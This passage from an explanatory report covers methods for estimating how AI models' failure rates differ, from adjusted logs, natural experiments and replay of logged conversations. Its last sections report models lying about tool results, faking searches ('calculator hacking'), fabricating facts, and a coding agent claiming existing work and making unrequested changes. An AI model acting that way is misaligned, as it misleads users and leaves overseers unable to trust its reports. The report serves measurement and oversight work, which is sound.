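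All of this concerns the choice to turn on an optional software feature, not a language model, and the confounders were columns in a table. Adjusting conversation logs for difficulty and intent would probably be harder, because both have to be inferred.

### Job training and advertising

The first well-known test of this kind used a 1970s job-training programme for people with very poor job prospects, including school dropouts and former prisoners. As Imbens and Xu recount, an experiment had randomly assigned people to the programme, and in the economist Robert LaLonde's data the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. In 1986 LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys and applied the adjustment methods of the day. The estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, which would mean the training had reduced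 earnings.

The main difficulty was that the men in the experiment overlapped too little with the men in the two surveys. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before the programme, while men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba returned to a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also recorded. They used propensity scores and discarded survey respondents who did not resemble the trainees. Their estimates came close to the experimental result of $1,794 for that subset.

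Young and Dillon applied their own procedure to versions of the same data. With one survey as the comparison group, their four methods gave estimates between $1,100 and $2,400, all within the margin of error of the experiment's estimate of $1,761. With the other survey, three methods gave about $1,000 and matching gave about −$1,300, compared with the experiment's estimate of $1,775.

Imbens and Xu conclude that modern methods tend to agree once an analyst has ensured overlap, but that they could all be wrong if an unrecorded confounder remains. Agreement among the methods shows only that the choice of method no longer matters much.

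Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer had far more data but got worse results in *Close Enough?* (2022). They examined 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, in which the company had withheld a campaign from a random group of users. To imitate an ordinary campaign, they ignored this control group and compared users who had seen the advertisement with users who were eligible to see it but had not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 user features, including Facebook's predictions of how likely each user was to respond. They measured lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of some action among the people who saw it.

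| Action | Median lift in the experiments | Doubly robust machine learning | Matching on propensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the median effect on late actions almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the statistical methods. Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and the outcome depends on the bids and on what Facebook predicts about the user at that moment. Its stored data did not include a record of each auction, so the researchers could not tell why one user saw the advertisement and a similar user did not. The users who saw it and those who did not were similar enough to compare, because chance events such as how far a user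 scrolled also affected who saw it.

The Microsoft and Facebook results suggest where adjustment is likely to work on AI logs. Opting in to the Windows feature depended heavily on how much people used their computers, which Microsoft had recorded. Facebook's system chose people partly because it predicted they would respond. Users who save a stronger model for work they expect to go badly are also choosing by expected outcome, so logs of people picking their own models are more like the Facebook case. Adjustment could work better or worse on logs from a router, depending on whether the company stored the information the router used to choose.

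Without an experiment, a large change after adjustment doesn't show that all the confounding has been removed. *The Importance of Being Causal* (2020) describes a study at LinkedIn of whether job advertisements with a title attract more applications. The raw difference was about 10%, and matching on hundreds of characteristics reduced it to 2.4%. The raw figure was therefore badly confounded, but 2.4% may also be wrong, because matching on a characteristic that nobody had recorded might have reduced it further.

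### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden confounder can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The E-value, a measure from epidemiology, does this for a ratio of two failure rates, RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the two-model example, the adjusted ratio is 12 ÷ 8.5 = 1.41, and the E-value is about 2.2. To fully explain away A's higher failure rate, a hidden confounder would have to be at least 2.2 times as common among A's tasks as among B's and make failure at least 2.2 times as likely, beyond the effect of difficulty. If either figure were below 2.2, the other would have to be higher to compensate.

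Whether an E-value of 2.2 is reassuring depends on how strong any remaining confounders could plausibly be. Hard tasks were four times as common among B's tasks as among A's, and they made failure five times as likely for A and 7.5 times as likely for B. A second confounder half as strong as difficulty could therefore overturn the result. The E-value does not account for chance, so analysts usually also calculate it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1.

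Another approach makes no assumption about confounders at all. A failed on 72 of the 1,000 tasks it handled, and it could have failed on anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 it didn't handle. Its failure rate over all 2,000 tasks is therefore between 3.6% and 53.6%. The same reasoning puts B's between 6.2% and 56.2%. The difference, A minus B, lies between

3.6 − 56.2 = −52.6 points and 53.6 − 6.2 = +47.4 points.

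For two options and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. So however large the log is, it can't show which model is better unless the analyst makes assumptions.

Weak assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the analyst knows that the router sent harder work to B but doesn't know which tasks were hard. She might assume that A would have done at least as badly on B's tasks as on its own, and that B would have done at least as well on A's tasks as on its own. A's overall rate is then at least 7.2% and B's is at most 12.4%, so A's rate minus B's is at least −5.2 points. Under these assumptions, the raw difference is the most favourable case for A rather than an estimate of the true effect.

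Researchers can test directly for hidden confounders with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment can't have affected but that the suspected confounders probably do affect. Imbens and Xu call these placebo tests. LaLonde used earnings in 1975, before the training, so any apparent effect of training on those earnings must come from differences between the groups. When Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the job-training data, such tests generally did not support the assumption of no hidden confounding. This is a reason for caution even about estimates that came close to the experimental result.

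An AI company could run a similar test on users who chose A or B in June, if all of them had used the same older model in May. After the same adjustments, the two groups should have had equal failure rates in May. If the rate was 3 percentage points higher among users who later chose A, differences in the users or their work could account for most of a 3.5-point gap in June.

A negative control can miss the confounder that matters. Young and Dillon compared devices without the feature in the experiment with those without it in the opt-in sample. After adjustment, they found no detectable difference in either outcome, including the one for which their main estimate was wrong. The check left out the devices whose owners had opted in, so it couldn't reveal anything unusual about them.

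Their sensitivity analysis was misleading in a different way, because it made the correct estimate look far more vulnerable to hidden confounding than the incorrect one. They calculated how much of the remaining variation, both in who had the feature and in the outcome, a hidden confounder would have to explain to bring each estimate to zero. The figure was 1.3% for the general measure, where the estimate matched the benchmark, and about 75% for the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong.

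The reason is that the analysis tested only whether the effect could be zero. The effect on general performance was real but tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations, so a weak confounder could have cancelled it. The effect on the targeted outcome was so large that hardly any confounder could have cancelled it, and the feature did have a strong effect in that direction. But an estimate that is far from zero can also be far from the true effect. By the E-value formula, a confounder would need a strength of about 3.8 to explain away a 54% decline, but only about 1.8 to make a true decline of 43% appear to be 54%.

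Young and Dillon also used the strongest recorded confounder of the general measure to estimate how much a plausible hidden confounder would change the result for the targeted outcome. Such a confounder would have moved the estimated decline by about one percentage point, but the actual error was about eleven points, so the recorded confounders were a poor guide to what was missing.

When the size of an effect matters, Young and Dillon recommend testing the estimate against values other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. If B is expensive enough that a company should switch to it only to avoid at least 3 failures per hundred tasks, the adjusted estimate of 3.5 is just above the threshold. A hidden confounder would need a strength of 2.2 to account for the whole difference between the models, but only about 1.3 to bring the difference below the threshold.

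## Can staggered releases, thresholds and outages stand in for an experiment?

Adjustment can't remove a confounder that nobody recorded. An analyst can look for occasions when something unrelated to the task decided which model answered. A company may release a model in one country before another, a router may switch models at a fixed score, or an overloaded server may pass requests to another model. Economists call these natural experiments. Like a coin toss, they can balance causes that no one thought of, but only if whatever decided the model had no other connection with the outcome. The analyst has to argue for that in each case.

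### Before and after a release

The simplest design compares the failure rate before a release with the rate afterwards. A more careful version, the interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later rates depart from it. Both assume that the rate would have stayed on its earlier path without the release. Prompt drift and simultaneous product changes like those in Claude Code break this assumption.

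The people who judge the answers can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes were on pairs of models that never changed. On average, visitors rated both answers as bad in 17.1% of votes. This share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair, and it also rose among votes from the same person. A before-and-after comparison three months apart would therefore make an unchanged model look about 5 percentage points worse.

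Automated graders have a similar problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in language models that mark essays. Every change affected how severely the model marked, with some making it harsher and others more lenient.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, used a before-and-after design to study an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, and the company changed the live agent three times. For each change, Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before it with the two after it. They also adjusted for who did the scoring, because a stricter reviewer had joined in May, and those lower scores hid an improvement in the raw averages.

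After the April change, the quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but critical failures, such as a lost session, rose by 4.7 percentage points. As a placebo test, Zhang and Esposito repeated the calculation for 23 April, when the model's vendor launched a version that micro1 did not adopt. The quality index moved by only 0.02, which is reassuring. Critical failures appeared to rise by 4.0 points, but this is weak evidence because two of the four batches were also in the comparison for the April change.

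The number of interviews makes such a comparison look more precise than it is. If every interview counts as independent evidence, the April rise in quality has a p-value of 0.008. But anything that happened in a given fortnight affected all of that fortnight's interviews, so the comparison has only four independent observations, and the p-value is 0.29. The largest jump in quality came in late May, when the company logged no release. It could have come from an unrecorded change to a setting, an update by the vendor or a change in the applicants, since software jobs had grown from 17% to 27% of interviews since March.

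### Users reached and not yet reached

A comparison group can show what would have happened without the release. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that did not get the new model from the change in a group that did. Suppose a company releases a model in one region only, with these failures per 1,000 conversations:

| Region | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
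| Model released | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Model not released | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.3 |

The estimated effect is −0.8 − (−0.3) = −0.5 failures per 1,000. The two regions can start with different failure rates, because the calculation uses only the change within each region. The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the release, failures in the first region would also have fallen by 0.3, to 2.7.

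Suppose the company also rewrote the system prompt in the release region that week, and the new prompt alone cut failures by 0.4. The model's effect was then only −0.1, but the calculation still gives −0.5. If the company had instead changed the prompt in the other region, causing 0.2 of the fall there, the background fall would have been 0.1 and the model's effect −0.7. The table looks the same in all three cases. Comparing the regions' trends in earlier months, the usual check on parallel trends, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the prompt changed at the same time as the model.

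If the log records prompt versions, the analyst can look for users in the release region who received the model without the new prompt, such as API customers who write their own. Otherwise, the estimate combines the effects of the model and the prompt.

The analyst also has to decide whether "parallel" means equal absolute changes or equal percentage changes. In the table, the choice barely affects the estimate, because the comparison region's fall of 0.3 is about 10%, and a 10% fall in the release region would be almost the same size. But if the comparison region had fallen from 6.2 to 5.6, also about 10%, assuming equal absolute changes would give an estimate of −0.2, while assuming equal percentage changes would still give about −0.5. A comparison group with a similar starting rate avoids this choice.

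Companies often release a model to one group of users after another. The first group may be paying customers or people who asked for early access, whose work may already be changing faster than other people's. Using an earlier group as the comparison for a later one can also hide the model's effect. Say the first group gets the model in May, and its failures fall by 0.3 in May and another 0.3 in June as people learn to use it. The second group gets the model in June, and its failures fall by 0.3 that month. Comparing the two groups' changes in June would show no effect. The comparison group should contain only users who don't have the model yet.

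The Chatbot Arena study by Chen and colleagues corrected for harsher judges in the same way, estimating each month's change in severity from other unchanged models and subtracting it from the results for the model in question. This reduced the average false trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do the same by keeping an old model available and having the same people judge it alongside the new one.

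### Building a comparison group from several others

When no single group resembles the one that got the new model, synthetic control combines several groups, weighted so that the combination matches the upgraded group's history. Suppose a business customer upgrades after three months with 3.0, 3.4 and 3.2 failures per 1,000. Of two customers that did not upgrade, one had 2.0, 2.8 and 2.4, and the other had 4.0 each month. Their average matches the upgraded customer's rate in all three months. If their average is 3.1 in the next month and the upgraded customer has 2.5, the estimated effect is −0.6.

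The method assumes that a combination that matched before the upgrade would have kept matching without it. This assumption is more convincing after a long run of stable rates than after three months. When failures are rare, much of the month-to-month change in their rate is chance, so the weights may be fitted to noise. Customers who stay on an old model can also be unusual. They may have software that an upgrade would break, and may change it while they wait.

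Analysts usually check whether −0.6 could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each customer that did not upgrade, as if it had. If the customer that did upgrade has the largest gap of the 10 customers, the p-value is 1 in 10, no matter how many conversations each customer had.

freeCodeCamp's *Product Experimentation with Synthetic Control*, a programming tutorial, illustrates the method with 50,000 simulated users in 50 workspaces. Half the workspaces receive a new model at week 20, and the other half keep the old one through week 29. The simulation therefore supplies ten weeks of comparison data, which a real company has only if it staggers the release.

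### When everyone gets the model at once

If a company upgrades all its users on the same day, no group shows what would have happened to failures without the release. The second row of the difference-in-differences table has no "after" entry, and synthetic control has no groups without the release to combine. The company could deliberately hold some users back, but Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, notes that many companies won't accept the cost of running an old model or giving some customers a worse product. Participants in a workshop with 15 online platforms also agreed that experiments of typical length are too short to measure the long-term outcomes that platforms care about most (*Evaluating for the long term*, 2026).

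Even when a system is released to everyone at once, a researcher can compare people whom it affects to different degrees. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which students could easily use AI to do their work with courses in which they could not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also acknowledges that the tools, students' use of them and teachers' grading policies all changed after the release.

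Tribbia, who works at Google, applies a similar idea to new versions of a language model. A version may improve more at coding than at creative writing, so programmers may benefit more than writers even though both have the same model. The method has three steps.

1. Raters score each version on each kind of task. A user's experienced quality is Q = Σ w × q, where w is the share of her work in a category and q is the current version's score for that category.
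2. The analyst subtracts the average Q of everyone on that version. The result shows how well the model suits this user's tasks compared with other people's.
3. The analyst estimates how engagement varies with this result, while controlling for version, week, subscription type and earlier engagement.

Controlling for model version removes anything that affected all users equally, such as the publicity around a launch. Tribbia also fixes each user's task shares at their values in the first seven weeks, so that users can't change the quality measure by moving towards tasks the model has become good at.

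The key assumption is that no unrecorded trait affects both a person's usual tasks and her later engagement. Tribbia warns that this would fail if software engineers' engagement followed a different path from creative writers' for reasons unrelated to the model. The method is more exposed to this problem than a comparison of uneven improvements would be, because it uses each version's quality, not its improvement. In Tribbia's simulated data, the coding score rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing score from 2.79 to 3.77. A user who only codes was therefore 0.71 points ahead of one who only writes at the start and 0.64 ahead at the end. Because the upgrades barely changed that gap, the method largely compares programmers with writers.

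Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and three versions. In the simulation, quality had a known effect of 1.0 (in log-odds) on the number of days a user was active.

| Method | Estimate, where the truth is 1.0 |
| --- | --- |
| Within-version method, three variants | 0.81–0.88 |
| Within-version method, corrected for measurement error | 1.017 |
| Difference-in-differences for each user | 0.779 |
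| No control for version | 0.629 |
| Current task shares instead of early ones | 0.616 |

The uncorrected method recovers 81–88% of the effect because seven weeks of use give only a rough picture of a person's usual tasks. The correction divides the estimate by 0.861, the average correlation between people's early and later task shares. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate is 0.915 to 1.109.

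The same correction made other estimates worse. For session length, the true value was 0.400, and the correction moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459. For the chance that a user leaves, the estimate was 36% too large before the correction and 58% too large after it. An analyst working with real data would not have the true values to check which estimates needed correcting.

All these results come from synthetic data, in which programmers and writers had no hidden differences that would bias the method. They show that the calculation works when its assumption holds, but they don't test whether it holds for real users. The outcome measured was engagement, which can rise because a model is useful or because it flatters people. Applying the method to safety would be harder, because a person's usual tasks directly affect how often she encounters failures. Someone who often asks about drug doses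 will have more chances to receive dangerous advice than someone who asks for spreadsheet formulas, however good the model is at either task.

### Just above and just below a router's cut-off

A router that switches models at a fixed score makes it possible to compare them even if the company never staggers a release. freeCodeCamp describes a router that estimates how confident a cheap model is about each request and sends the request to a premium model if the confidence is below 0.85. The premium model therefore gets harder requests overall, but a request at 0.849 is almost the same as one at 0.851. A regression discontinuity design uses this similarity by comparing outcomes just below the cut-off with outcomes just above it.

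The key assumption is that everything else that affects failure changes smoothly at the cut-off. For example, requests can get steadily easier as confidence rises, as long as their difficulty doesn't jump at 0.85. To account for this trend, the analyst fits a line on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the lines at 0.85. Using a narrower band of scores makes the requests more alike but leaves fewer to compare.

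AI products can break the assumption in several ways. The router may give the premium model a different system prompt or more time to reason, in which case the gap includes the effect of those differences as well as the model's. Developers may learn which wording gets the premium model and add it to their requests. An unusual number of requests just below 0.85 would be a warning sign of this. A company may also retrain its router, as OpenAI did with the one in GPT-5, so that a score of 0.85 means something different each week. A router that weighs several factors may have no single cut-off.

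Even a valid estimate applies only to requests near the cut-off. The textbook chapter *Regression Discontinuity* points out that cases far from the threshold may differ systematically from those near it. The design could show that the premium model is worth its price for requests of middling difficulty, but it would not show anything about the hardest requests, which may worry a safety team most.

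### Accidents that shift requests between models

An instrument is something that changes which option a case receives but affects the outcome in no other way. Server load could be one. Suppose a company sends 10% of requests to model B in quiet hours and 30% in busy hours, when model A's servers are full, and failures are 2.65 per 1,000 in quiet hours and 2.55 in busy ones. The estimated effect of B is

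change in failure rate ÷ change in B's share = −0.10 ÷ 0.20 = −0.5 per 1,000.

The division is needed because load changed the model for only a fifth of requests. The estimate applies only to those requests, and it assumes that load never moves requests the other way, from B to A.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in a trial at Alibaba's customer service operation, where some staff had access to an AI assistant but did not always use it. Access was randomly assigned, which made it a good instrument for use. The effect of using the assistant was about four times the effect of having access to it. Full use cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 32.3%.

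Server load is a much weaker stand-in for an experiment. Busy hours may bring more office work and fewer personal conversations, and slow answers may make people give up. A company might also shorten its models' reasoning when demand is high, although Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A better comparison uses requests that arrived in the same minute and went to different models depending on which server was free.

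Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that at first sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, where the answers were worse. On 29 August 2025, a routine change to load balancing increased the misrouting, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Because the change had nothing to do with what users were asking, it could in principle serve as an instrument for estimating the effect of the wrong server.

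However, two other bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and the other may have affected it too. Comparing early August with the worst hour would therefore mix the effects of several bugs. Comparing 27–28 August with the days just after the load-balancing change would be better, because the other bugs were present in both periods.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually did too. A conversation with 20 misrouted messages was therefore close to one independent observation, and an analyst who counted it as 20 would overstate the certainty of the results. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one misrouted message. Comparing them with the other 70% would confuse the effect of misrouting with that of heavier use, because people who sent more messages had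 more chances to be affected.

Outages change access more abruptly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) used five-minute intervals and found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% while ChatGPT was down. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied a longer interruption, Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. It found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than those in less exposed firms.

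Both studies estimate the effect of having access to ChatGPT, not of using one model rather than another. To compare two models, an analyst needs an outage in which one model's requests are rerouted to the other. Even then, people with tasks that can wait may come back later, so the second model may receive an unusually high share of urgent requests. If heavy demand caused the outage, whatever drove that demand may also affect the failure rate.

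### Two sound designs, two answers

Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, used a randomised trial and a discontinuity to study Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn to read English. The trial, with 7,750 students, tested personalised story recommendations in one section of the app. The recommendations raised engagement by 60% in that section and by 14% across the whole app. The company then offered recommendations to students who met an eligibility threshold, and the researchers followed them for five months. The discontinuity estimate for students who received recommendations in this period was 2.5 times the trial's.

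The trial and the discontinuity design could both be right, because they cover different groups of students at different times. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper, reports that the trial lasted two weeks and included only students who had already interacted with at least 60 stories. The discontinuity estimate describes students near the eligibility threshold during the later deployment. These students may have had different needs from those in the trial, and the stories on offer may have changed.

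The larger estimate more plausibly comes from a difference in the students or the deployed system than from the longer follow-up. The gains were concentrated in users' first weeks and then diminished, so a longer period should have lowered the average. According to the 2026 paper, a trial of an algorithm may give a lower bound on its effect at full scale, but one app is weak evidence for a general rule.

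The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose an upgrade prevents 0.4 failures per 1,000 conversations among established users and 1.0 among new ones. A trial of established users and a threshold that affects new users would give estimates that differ by a factor of 2.5, and both would be correct. If new users accounted for 20% of conversations, the effect on all traffic would be 0.52, which matches neither estimate. An analyst can check this explanation by repeating both estimates for the same kind of user in the same weeks. If the estimates still differ by more than chance would explain, at least one design's assumptions have probably failed.

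### How many failures each design needs

Suppose a new model lowers failures from 2.7 to 2.2 per 1,000, as in the regional example. The table shows roughly how many graded conversations each design needs for an 80% chance of detecting this drop, if all the design's assumptions hold.

| Design | Conversations to grade | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after | 310,000 | It compares two rates |
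| Difference-in-differences | 1.4 million | It combines four rates, each with its own chance error |
| Discontinuity | 1.2 million near the cut-off | Fitting a slope on each side quadruples the number |
| Instrument that moves 20% of requests | 8 million | Dividing by 0.2 magnifies chance error fivefold |

If only 2% of requests have scores near the cut-off, the discontinuity design needs a log of about 60 million requests. With 10,000 requests on each side, the analyst would expect about 27 failures from one model and 22 from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

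Many serious failures are much rarer. Detecting the same percentage fall in the rate of a violation that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations takes 27 times as many conversations, or about 38 million for difference-in-differences. If each cell of the regional table held about 200,000 conversations, the size of OpenAI's sample, it would contain about 20 violations. Difference-in-differences would then detect a tripling of the rate about three times in four, but a doubling less than half the time.

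For rare failures, a staggered release is the most useful of these designs, provided the company grades enough traffic and the effect is large. Releasing to many small groups is better than releasing to one large region, where a local event could be mistaken for the model's effect no matter how many conversations the company grades. A before-and-after series needs the fewest conversations and can give early warning of a sharp rise in failures, such as one from a broken filter, but it rests on the least reliable assumption. Discontinuities and instruments suit common outcomes, such as whether code runs or a user has to rephrase a request.

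A company can reduce the cost of grading by screening all traffic with a cheap classifier and sending only the flagged conversations to a better grader. It can also measure a warning sign that is more common than serious failures, such as partial compliance with dangerous requests. If that happens in 2% of conversations in a risky category, a few thousand conversations per group are enough to detect a drop to 1%. But this works only if the warning sign is related to serious failures in the same way under both models. A new model might refuse more borderline requests and still give full answers to the most dangerous ones.

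## What can be learned by replaying logged conversations with another model?

Replay gives both models the same requests, whereas a natural experiment can compare only similar ones. A company can also use replay before the new model has any users. The main evidence on how well it works comes from the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, who used replay to forecast how often new models would misbehave.

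### From a log to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close to the real product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
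4. The team adds any new kinds to the list and fixes a grading prompt for each category. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

GPT-5 Thinking graded only the final response in each conversation. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concerned deception and similar misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

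### What replay holds fixed

Let r(X → Y) be the failure rate of model X on prefixes from model Y's deployment. An analyst can compare a new model with an old one by calculating

r(new → old) − r(old → old).

Both models answer the same conversation prefixes, so any difference between their answers can't come from who the user was, how hard the task was or why the user chose the old model, even if nobody recorded those things.

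Comparing the new model's replay with the old model's real traffic loses part of this advantage. Suppose the old model fails 20 times per 100,000 responses, and half of these failures involve a tool that the replay environment lacks. If the new model behaves identically, its replay will show 10 failures per 100,000, so it will seem to have halved the failure rate, even though replaying the old model would also show 10.

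Some problems remain even when both models are replayed. The log leaves out the users and products that the company excluded. The grader may be better at spotting one model's failures than the other's. A forecast of the new model's real failure rate depends on next month's requests resembling last month's and on the replay environment behaving like the product.

### How the forecasts compared with real traffic

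Williams and colleagues compared replay with the "challenging prompts" tests in OpenAI's system cards, which use real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These tests cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of disallowed content in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

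Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where the tests recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, replay would score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

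| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, the forecast implied a steep fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled.

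Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can reach a high correlation without predicting how a new model will differ from the old one, because some behaviours are far more common than others whichever model is in use. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both.

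The team had preregistered a formal version of this comparison, meaning that it published its hypotheses and tests before looking at the results. If a forecast is p and the grader flags K of N real responses, the forecast's penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N.

A lower penalty means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Replay had a lower penalty than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The test therefore did not support the claim that replay forecasts better than assuming no change. Common behaviours can dominate this average, and it would have favoured replay if the fabricated facts category had been left out.

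Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed most. It had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 others. But the change in a rate is the error from using the old rate as a forecast, so selecting the categories that changed most selects those where the old rate did worst. A developer also can't know in advance which categories those will be.

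A second preregistered test compared replay with rates estimated from the challenging prompts. Replay did better in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The p-value had been 0.006 before the team corrected an error in the baseline. They found the error after seeing the results, so they say the result should not be called confirmatory. They also corrected a mistyped rate for fabricated facts that had favoured replay in the first test, which raised that test's p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

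The forecasts in both tests date from 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The team had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release, and then improved its method. Those earlier forecasts did not clearly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

### Why the environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can be wrong because the old prefixes differ from the new ones or because the replay environment differs from the product. Replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment separates the two:

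r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ real rate].

The first bracket compares different prefixes with the same model and environment, while the second compares different environments with prefixes from the same deployment. For example, suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, replay on new prefixes gives 10, and replay on old prefixes gives 15. The replay environment halves the rate and the old prefixes raise it by half, so the two errors partly cancel and the forecast of 15 is only 25% too low.

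The environment accounted for most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been the 2.5-fold difference between old and new conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that the environment errors arose mainly because they generated the replayed responses with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. A more basic difficulty is that a log preserves the words of a conversation but not the websites, files and services the model could reach at the time. Tool use can't be the whole explanation, though, because the forecast for lying about tools was almost exact.

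A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this check gave a median error of 1.2-fold for GPT-5.5, and that most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance could explain them. OpenAI forecast the behaviour of its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by comparing a replay of that model with a replay of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. The errors cancel only if the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which might not be true if the new model uses tools more often.

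The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall by about 40%. OpenAI treated a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and didn't correct for testing several categories. If ten categories hadn't changed, this rule could still flag about one of them by chance.

The estimates are sensitive to the method. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would break the harassment policy, and warned that the method was still experimental and sometimes had significant biases. In July, OpenAI estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant change in harassment from GPT-5.5, so most of the drop probably reflects changes in measurement. OpenAI said its method had changed too much to check the GPT-5.5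 forecasts fairly, so the final step of the procedure was missing for that release.

### Replaying agents without letting them act

An agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk causing the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex and for which the full state of the code was available.

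The simulator could consult four sources of information:

- the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 then judged which of two endings to the same session was real and which was simulated. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these sources, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, when it used all four.

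This is good evidence of realism, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed flaws that another model would notice. A convincing session could also lack the rare conditions that lead to misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave misbehaviour rates "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The original session becomes a less useful guide when the new model acts differently, so the simulation may be least reliable where the two models differ most.

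OpenAI used such replays to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 as coding agents. It reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all the incidents were minor. The team grouped the flagged sessions and found specific habits behind the difference. For example, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own and made changes when the user had only asked a question. These details help developers decide what to fix even if the forecast rates are imprecise.

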